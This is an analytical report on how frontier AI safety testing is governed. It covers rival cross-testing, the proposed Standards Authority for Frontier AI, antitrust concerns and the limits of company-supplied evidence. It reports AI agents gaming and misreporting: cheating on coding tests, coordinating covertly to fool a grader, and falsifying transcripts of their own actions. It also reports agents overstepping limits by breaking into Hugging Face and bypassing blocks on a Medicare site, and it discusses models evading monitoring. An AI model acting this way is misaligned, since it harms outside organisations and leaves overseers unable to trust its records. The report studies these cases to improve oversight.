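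All the tested models were already available to customers, so the exercise could not have delayed a dangerous release. The companies chose the tests, the models and what to publish. Access also depended on their commercial relationship. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaching its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. A public institute would not want its access to depend on such a dispute.

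The two companies later discussed making the arrangement permanent. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September 2026. SBS's Korean summary of that report, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, says the companies' lawyers worked early in 2026 on a legally binding contract for each to look for weaknesses and hidden risks in the other's models. A person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies ever concluded the contract, and both companies declined to comment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, treats the negotiations as ongoing. Neither account shows that a contract is in force.

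The reported terms would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models and forbidden it to keep the other's data. A ban on keeping data protects against copying, but might leave little for an institute to examine if it later wanted to check a finding. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI agents, the models that caused most alarm that year, spent four days hacking other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic could not have tested those agents beforehand under a contract limited to commercial models.

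Elon Musk proposed on 15 September 2026 that rival laboratories review one another's models before release. Such reviews would fill this gap, but they would also show each company what its competitors were about to sell. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has instead backed Anthropic's proposal to place independent evaluators inside each company.

Rivals have the skills and the motive to find each other's flaws. They also have a motive to hold back, since a damaging report could prompt one in return the next year. Nothing in the 2025 reports suggests that the companies held back, but doing so would be harder if a public institute or an outside evaluator chose some of the tests.

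### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The most ambitious plan for common standards would replace such one-off exercises with a permanent organisation. In its June 2026 white paper, Google called for a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, which the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a more detailed version on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

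Hassabis modeled his proposed Standards Body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees US brokers under government supervision. The Standards Body would keep a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, makers of such models would voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests. Once the process had been shown to work, Frontier-class models would have to pass it before release in the US.

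Industry would provide most of the body's money. Hassabis argues that the body needs enough to hire world-class specialists and buy computing power for large-scale tests, a fair point given how little public institutes have. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, and TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that independent members would have a majority. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter and could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

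Under Hassabis's proposal, the laboratories would help write the tests at first, and the body would develop its own held-out tests later. This order is practical because the companies have most of the expertise, but it gives them the most influence when the body is making its first decisions, including what counts as a dangerous score. The proposal also leaves open who would decide whether the process had proved itself, and companies that preferred voluntary tests could argue for years that it hadn't.

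Rivals welcomed Hassabis's plan. Altman called it "thoughtful" and Musk thought it a good place to start, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes tech regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis told the Los Angeles Times that the two ideas were "very compatible" (*DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, 2026). Both men want models tested before release, but they disagree on a major question, whether a public agency or an industry-funded body should have the authority to stop a model.

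Three days after Hassabis published, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan modelled on FINRA, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent involved (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the work had halted. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which summarises later reporting by The Information, says the White House had told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to find consensus in the industry before the government became involved.

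According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were already in discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

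On 24 September the plan acquired a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a target date. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Stan (2026) had not independently verified it in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The table compares the September plan with what Hassabis had requested.

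| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA as reported, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government role | Federal oversight | None at the start, though some company representatives hope for a later relationship |
| Testing before release | The body tests models itself, with federal agencies and national laboratories | SAFA supports outside organisations that test; its members disagree about whether it should also test |
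| Other work | Best practice for laboratories; repair of serious flaws after release | Guidelines for reporting incidents; qualifications for auditors; working definitions of companies' voluntary pledges |
| Cost of failing | None at first, later exclusion from the US market | No enforcement powers announced |

The companies still set the standards, but at least for now they no longer face a federal supervisor or the prospect of a compulsory test. Some of their standards work would still be useful. Two companies that both promise "independent testing" may mean very different things, and a common definition would show which of them had done less. Common rules on incidents would help an institute compare companies' records. Someone also needs to establish who is competent to audit an AI developer. Under the White House accord of September 2026, companies have agreed to hire an external auditor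 by the end of December (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*), so they may choose auditors before SAFA has said what an auditor should know.

The auditor qualifications give SAFA more influence than may be obvious. If SAFA decides who may examine its founders, a strict evaluator could lose work by failing to qualify, and evaluators would know this when they wrote their reports. Two of the people reportedly being considered as scientific advisers show how small the field is. Beth Barnes runs METR, an outside evaluator that might need SAFA's approval. Paul Christiano advises the US centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both have relevant expertise, but each would need to stay out of some decisions.

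The working group had not settled how SAFA would divide the testing with the US centre. Some members thought the centre lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and wanted SAFA to run additional tests, which could catch flaws the centre missed. But the centre's lack of resources is also a reason to fund it better. If companies came to regard SAFA's test as the one that mattered, they might give SAFA earlier access and better technical help than they gave the centre. SAFA also could not take over classified testing without government help. A sensible division would therefore let SAFA write methods and run routine tests, while the centre kept its own access to the models and the right to repeat any test.

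As of 4 December 2026, SAFA still appears to be a plan. Neither the companies nor any major news organisation seems to have announced a launch, which is targeted for early 2027. The group's earlier shortlists included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, for chair. For chief executive, they included Arati Prabhakar, who advised the Biden administration, and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), and he has said he will spend more time on policy.

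### Do the companies need an antitrust waiver?

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 turned a technical plan into a political dispute. He called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and said that some safety talks between competitors would need "a narrow waiver" from antitrust law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver and said that OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

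Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust authorities, responded on 15 September. Giving a personal opinion and without naming Anthropic, he said that companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time are seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes the phrase "moat-digging" to the Trump administration. In business jargon, a moat is whatever protects a company from new competitors, so the phrase is a fair summary of Ferguson's complaint. Law360 also describes the exemption that companies have sought as "broad", where Amodei had written "narrow".

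Ferguson's earlier remarks help explain his suspicion. In August he called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)). If he is right, the leading companies have more to gain from a rule that raises the cost again.

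A harsher objection came from Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian competitor much smaller than the three companies. On 13 September he accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but argues that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" cannot write them behind an antitrust waiver. A week later, paying subscribers brought an antitrust class action over the companies' support for a slowdown.

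Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because they were discussing different kinds of cooperation. US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement almost automatically, especially those between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others, normally including agreements to write a common test, by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Critics of the waiver cited by The Indian Express also point to the antitrust authorities' earlier advice on cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore has good reason to think it can discuss test methods with its rivals.

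A joint slowdown is much riskier. If three competitors agree to release fewer models, or to train them more slowly, they have limited output, whatever their reasons. The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A company that says "racing is dangerous, so we agreed to stop" would be making nearly the same argument. Some of the experts who criticised Amodei think existing doctrine would allow coordination to prevent a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers may not want it to be the test case.

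### When a safety rule keeps competitors out

A rule can exclude a competitor even if it doesn't limit output, and this has happened at standards bodies before. In the 1980s, a US association was about to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wiring in buildings. Makers of steel conduit packed its annual meeting with new members whose fees they had paid, and the plastic product lost by four votes. The steel makers said they were worried about fire. That risk may have been real, but the people judging it had a commercial interest in keeping plastic conduit out. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust law when they influenced a standard this way.

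A standard's costs can exclude a company even if nobody planned it. Suppose a standard requires a safety department, an annual audit and a secure testing laboratory, at $30 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $30 billion, but 20% for one with revenue of $150 million. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentator's blog post, makes this argument about the White House accord, which asks for internal controls that its signatories largely have already. If the accord later becomes law, smaller developers would have to build those controls.

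Developers of open-weight models may also be unable to follow some rules. For example, a rule might require a company to watch for misuse, block offending users and repair flaws after release. A company can do all three if it keeps its model on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, it has no control over the copies other people have downloaded. Such a rule would in effect ban open weights.

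A joint rule that excludes open-weight developers may sometimes be justified. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, there is good reason not to publish its weights, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. A rule is suspect when it excludes developers for reasons unconnected with danger, such as lacking a particular kind of committee. The rule should therefore specify the result, for example that a model must give no significant help with a listed set of weapons tasks, even after testers have spent a stated amount of effort trying to elicit it. An open-weight developer can meet that requirement by training its model differently. The testers would have to try retraining the model, since anyone who downloads it can do the same.

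Hassabis's proposal partly addresses the objection by exempting start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier thresholds. This protects the smallest developers but does less for a company like Cohere, which would face the full cost as soon as its models became good enough to compete with the leaders. The Standards Body would also set the thresholds. If the leading companies dominated it, they could lower the thresholds when a challenger came close, or raise them to exempt their own weaker models from testing. Charging fees in proportion to revenue and having the body pay for the computing power used in tests would reduce the burden on a challenger. An independent majority on the board and published reasons for each change in the thresholds would make manipulation harder.

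US law already describes a fair standards body. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 reduces the damages that a qualifying body may owe if it notifies the antitrust authorities of its work. To qualify, the body must be open, balance the interests of those affected, follow due process, provide appeals and work by consensus. SAFA would struggle to show balance if its three founders made the decisions. The Act protects the standards body rather than the companies that take part, so it would not by itself give Amodei what he asked for.

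A workable arrangement would keep prices, release dates and training plans out of SAFA's meetings and leave any slowdown to a public authority. Companies and their smaller rivals could submit evidence that development had become too dangerous, and the authority would decide whether to impose a slowdown, on whom and for how long. If Congress granted a waiver, it could set an expiry date, limit the waiver to named safety topics and require minutes that the antitrust authorities could inspect. Ferguson's objection would still partly apply, because companies can lobby the public authority too, but they would no longer decide among themselves how fast to compete.

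Gomez objects to who writes the rules, which is easier to address than an objection to rules themselves would be. Cohere accuses the leading laboratories of forming a cartel, but it has signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, in which it promises to develop and follow common technical standards along with two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the French developer Mistral. The process also includes six governments. Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit reported on the call in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

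Britain's AI Security Institute offers another way to bring in smaller companies. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, sets out plans to work with developers and others on technical practices that could later inform formal standards. The institute says it does not want to impose requirements, so the leading companies could still ignore the resulting practices. But it sells no models, so it could consider a proposal from Cohere on the same terms as one from Google.

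## How evidence supplied by companies can mislead

A public institute such as Britain's relies on industry evidence, which can mislead even if the institute is impartial and every sentence in the evidence is true. Before a test result reaches the institute, the company has usually chosen the question, the amount of effort, the version of the model, the scoring rule, and which results to release and when. Each choice may make the model look safer than it is, even if the company had a legitimate reason for it.

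### Choosing the question, the effort and the model

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study what the agents had done. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, describes the limits of the agreement in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agreement covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were any good.

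A narrow scope made sense for three people who spent six days at OpenAI. But a government would probably first want to know whether OpenAI should have stopped the attack sooner, and it could not learn that from their report.

A company that would rather not find a dangerous ability can also put little effort into eliciting it, and an outsider would struggle to prove that this was deliberate. The Hugging Face attack shows how strongly effort can affect the result. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to agents that used an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort", and says that some agents tried riskier strategies as they used more. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of the agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's public products offer. If OpenAI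 had tested the same models only on a customer's budget, it might have found nothing alarming and honestly reported that.

A company can also submit a version of its model that differs from the one people will use. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. It came second. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower when LMArena added it. LMArena measures popularity rather than safety, but a company could make the same switch in a safety test.

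Even a test of the right version may miss a company's most dangerous model. METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, on 26 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Sol took part in the attack, but Greenblatt estimates it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so an institute that tests only commercial models would not have examined it.

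### One set of results, three scores

METR's evaluation of Sol is the clearest example of how much a scoring rule can matter. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives the model tasks of known length, records which it completes and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol attempted more than 100 coding tasks, each of which takes people between a few minutes and a day.

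Sol often cheated. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR then calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

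| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

An example with invented numbers shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate is 30%. If it counts as success, the rate is 80%. If the tester discards the five cheating attempts, the model has solved three of the remaining five, or 60%, and the tester has half as much data. METR had most difficulty with long tasks, where it had little data to begin with.

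The right way to score cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. An employer who wants a working program should count a cheat as a failure. A government worried about hacking should be more careful with this standard rule, because it gives a model no credit for breaking into hidden files, which is a relevant skill. But counting every cheat as a success would treat passing a badly built test as proof that the model can do weeks of work without cheating.

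METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Because its own measurement had failed, METR, an outside evaluator, had to rely more on evidence from industry.

METR published all three estimates, so nobody had reason to be misled. But a company with the same data could have published only the 11.3-hour estimate. That figure would have been correct under a standard method, and readers would not have known that another rule gave a result more than 20 times as high.

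### How much a clean result should reassure

A simple calculation shows how weak testing and selective reporting combine. Suppose an institute believes, before any test, that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. If the test wrongly flags 5% of the safe models, 760 of the 800 pass.

A strong test detects 90% of the 200 dangerous models and misses 20. Those 20 make up 2.6% of the test's 780 clean results. A weak test detects only half of the dangerous models and misses 100, which make up 11.6% of its 860 clean results.

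The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *m* is the probability that a dangerous model produces the reported result, and *c* is the same probability for a safe model, then

P(dangerous, given the report) = 0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8*c*).

Now suppose the company runs the weak test three times and reports only a clean run. If the runs are independent, a dangerous model fails all three with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The other 87.5% of dangerous models, 175 out of 200, produce at least one clean run for the company to report. Practically all of the 800 safe models do too. The chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous is therefore 175 in 975, or 18%, only slightly lower than the institute's initial estimate of 20%.

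| What the company does | Dangerous models reported clean (of 200) | Safe models reported clean (of 800) | Chance that a model reported clean is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the strong test once | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Runs the weak test once | 100 | 760 | 11.6% |
| Runs the weak test three times and reports only a clean run | 175 | About 800 | 18% |
| Runs the weak test three times, reports every run, and all three are clean | 25 | 686 | 3.5% |

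If the institute mistook the selected run for a single run of the strong test, it would estimate the danger at 2.6% when it was 18%. But if the company reports every run, three clean runs of the same weak test are almost as reassuring as one clean run of the strong test. An institute should therefore ask how many times the company ran a test before asking for the score.

The independence assumption overstates the value of reporting every run, because repeated runs often miss the same problems, for instance because they all use the same questions. If the three runs always gave the same answer, repeating the test would leave the figure at 11.6%.

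A lack of published results can also be a sign of danger. In the example, about 25 of the 200 dangerous models never produce a clean run, compared with almost none of the safe ones. If an institute knows that a company ran the tests and would publish any clean result, it should be very worried when the company publishes nothing. It can't draw that conclusion without knowing that the tests took place.

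### Who decides what the public sees

Outside evaluators don't fully solve selective publication if the company can veto what they publish. METR evaluated OpenAI's model Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It attached a similar notice to its earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

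A company's power to veto reports affects what readers can infer, even if the company never uses it. Readers see only the reports the company has approved, much like an institute that sees only a clean run. To interpret those reports, they would need to know how many evaluations the company had commissioned and whether it had ever blocked a report.

Companies also choose what to disclose about their own promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models for flaws. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two people separately scored every company on every indicator.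 They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. The individual scores listed in the paper average 52.5%, but this small discrepancy does not affect the conclusion. The discrepancy is larger for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the abstract gives an average of 17% and the results section gives 22.9%. The 17% figure is more plausible, because eleven companies scored zero on this commitment and none earned full marks on its three indicators, so the average cannot be higher than 20.8%.

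These scores measure what companies have shown publicly, which may differ from what they have done. A company might protect its weights well but say little about how, because the details could help a thief. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% and the others 40.7%. Membership may not explain that gap, because the members are also among the largest developers and all six were among the first to sign.

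The average level of disclosure hides a large difference between types of information. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which customers also want to know. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them and require companies to publish it.

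### What sponsorship does to research elsewhere

Medical researchers have measured for decades how much a company's involvement changes the results of trials. They collect many trials of similar treatments, sort them by who paid, and compare how often the results favour the treatment. There seems to be no comparable measurement for AI safety tests.

Cochrane, which specialises in systematic reviews of medical evidence, has combined many of these comparisons. Its 2012 review found that industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. At that ratio, if half of independently funded studies were positive, 66% of industry-funded ones would be. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*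 reports that industry-funded studies were also less likely to find harms. Cochrane's 2017 update included 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, and *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes its results as the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews.

In the 2012 review, the industry-funded studies did no worse than the others on risk of bias, a standard measure of how well researchers designed and ran a trial. One explanation for their more favourable outcomes was that the data in these studies did not justify their conclusions. An inspector who checked only the methods would have missed this, which should worry anyone who plans to audit AI companies that way.

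Mixed funding may make results less likely to favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compared trials funded entirely by industry with trials that also had other funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 fully industry-funded trials and 80% of the 106 with mixed funding. But companies might prefer to be the only funder of trials they expect to have favourable results, so the difference doesn't prove that adding another funder reduces bias.

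It is also hard to find out what sponsors did. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs. Of these, 95 declared industry funding, and only 20 of those 95 described the sponsor's role.

A rival's money can bias results in the other direction. For a class of diabetes drugs, *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones* found less favourable results when a competitor had sponsored the trial. If the same applies to AI, OpenAI and Anthropic may be too harsh when they test each other's models, rather than too lenient. An institute would still be better off with both a company's own results and its rival's, since it could investigate where they disagreed.

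Some studies find no link between sponsorship and positive results. In surgery, five of eleven studies found a link and six did not. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in 67 trials of supplements in infant formula, but only 11 of those trials were independently funded, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Of the 40 industry-funded trials, 32 (80%) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 7 of the 11 independent ones (64%). The ratio, 1.26, is close to Cochrane's.

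Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking published between 1980 and 1995. About 94% of the reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 13% of the others. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that authors with industry links were 88 times more likely to reach that conclusion, but 88 is a ratio of odds. In terms of probability, they were roughly seven times as likely to reach it. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them.

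The mechanisms in these studies probably apply to AI. A developer, like a drug company, can choose the comparison, publish the better result and write a summary that overstates the findings. But the studies' estimates of the size of the effect do not apply, because AI tests vary widely and models change every few months. Drug trials address narrow questions and measure similar outcomes, so reviewers can pool hundreds of them. The tobacco figure is an especially poor guide because it comes from an industry defending a single product against a single charge.

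The direction of the bias is also harder to predict with AI than with drugs. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look effective and harmless. An AI developer wants customers to think its model is powerful and officials to think it is under control. A report that a model can find serious security flaws may alarm an institute but attract a buyer.

### Competing accounts of the Hugging Face attack

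The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a rare case where a company's account can be compared with what independent researchers found. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, which requires a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks may have no solution. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but they found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

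| | OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI, 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the agents attacked | To get the test's solutions | To look up solutions, and to satisfy a grader they thought would reject their answers | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked |
| Which models took part | GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" | Mainly an internal research model, comparable in scale to Sol | Mainly the same internal model |
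| Earlier warning signs | None mentioned | Staff saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May | Mostly outside the agreed scope |

In the first account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) said they wanted the answers. Hugging Face's July report gave a similar explanation, according to Fortune (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents attacked mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

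If the agents were only trying to get answers, testers could keep the answers somewhere safer, but if they were trying to deceive a scorer, testers also have to ask whether they can trust their own records. This matters to any institute that relies on a company's logs, because METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the transcripts of their actions and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined.

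OpenAI's August account was much closer to METR's. The company still called the search for solutions a main cause, but added that most agents already had the right code and kept going because of concerns about the grader.

The accounts of detection changed more. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was accurate, but the discovery came a week after the attack and three days after Hugging Face's announcement. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports, citing a talk OpenAI gave in August, that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked.

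An internal OpenAI team had already seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board. It had described its July findings as preliminary, and the people who wrote them may not have known either. An institute should therefore record the date of each company statement and expect early ones to be incomplete, even if the company is being candid.

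The independent account also has weaknesses. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from it, apart from a general description of the terms. OpenAI allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR says its report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

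METR depends on good relations with companies, and its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. In a footnote to the report, they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Their access did improve after they told OpenAI that its data was incomplete. The company invited them back in mid-August and gave them a fuller set.

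Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report also left out the instructions the company gave the agents. METR had observed in its evaluation of Sol that the wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats. Without that text, outsiders cannot tell how much the instructions contributed to the attack.

### Late disclosure in the Medicare case

Late evidence can also mislead, because officials make decisions in the meantime as if nothing had happened. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around the blocks on a government website for Medicare statistics and read files that were not public. Australia's government later released emails and messages about the case, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives most of the timeline below.

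| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the statistics website. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has documented the breach internally after reviewing old training and test runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox. |
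| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs Australia's cyber intelligence agency and takes the website offline. |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes reports on six other incidents. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it. |

OpenAI took about twelve weeks to tell the agency. It took nearly eight weeks to document the breach, then waited another four. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but the website stayed online with a flaw that OpenAI knew about and the website's owner did not. OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning and finished its investigation afterwards.

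The six reports of 16 September could also have misled readers, because they did not appear to mention the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for at least a month. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests an explanation. OpenAI's disclosure rules put incidents that affect outsiders on a slower track, and all six reports came from faster ones. There are good security reasons for such a rule, but it means the first cases the public sees may exclude those that affected outsiders. OpenAI could have published the number of cases still waiting without identifying anyone.

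The government caused some of the delay. Its AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived, when an adviser to the responsible minister asked whether anyone had told the institute. The agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, so public bodies, too, may want to control when bad news comes out.

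The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI had said in an email that its review found no evidence of access to patient records, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September used very similar wording. Agency staff were still going through their logs that day to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI reported. OpenAI's claim seems to have been correct, but the government included it in a briefing before it had finished checking it.

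### What makes company evidence credible

Companies can fairly reply that the public would know much less without their evidence. Services Australia does not appear to have noticed the breach of its website in almost three months. It learned of the breach because OpenAI had searched through what the company described as billions of training and evaluation runs. No institute could have done that search without OpenAI's records.

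Companies also publish findings that hurt them. OpenAI disclosed in August that its training may have encouraged the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because some agents had received rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment. The independent researchers did not examine that training, so the public knows about it only from OpenAI. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. If an institute treated every admission as proof of negligence, it would probably receive fewer admissions.

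In its June evaluation, METR went further and drew reassurance from such admissions. Because OpenAI had detected and shared cases in which its models cheated or concealed misbehaviour, METR thought the company would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. This argument weakened the day after METR published, when OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about the agents' activity but staff let the evaluation continue. METR had also noted that if later models appear to misbehave less, they may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's systems to tell which.

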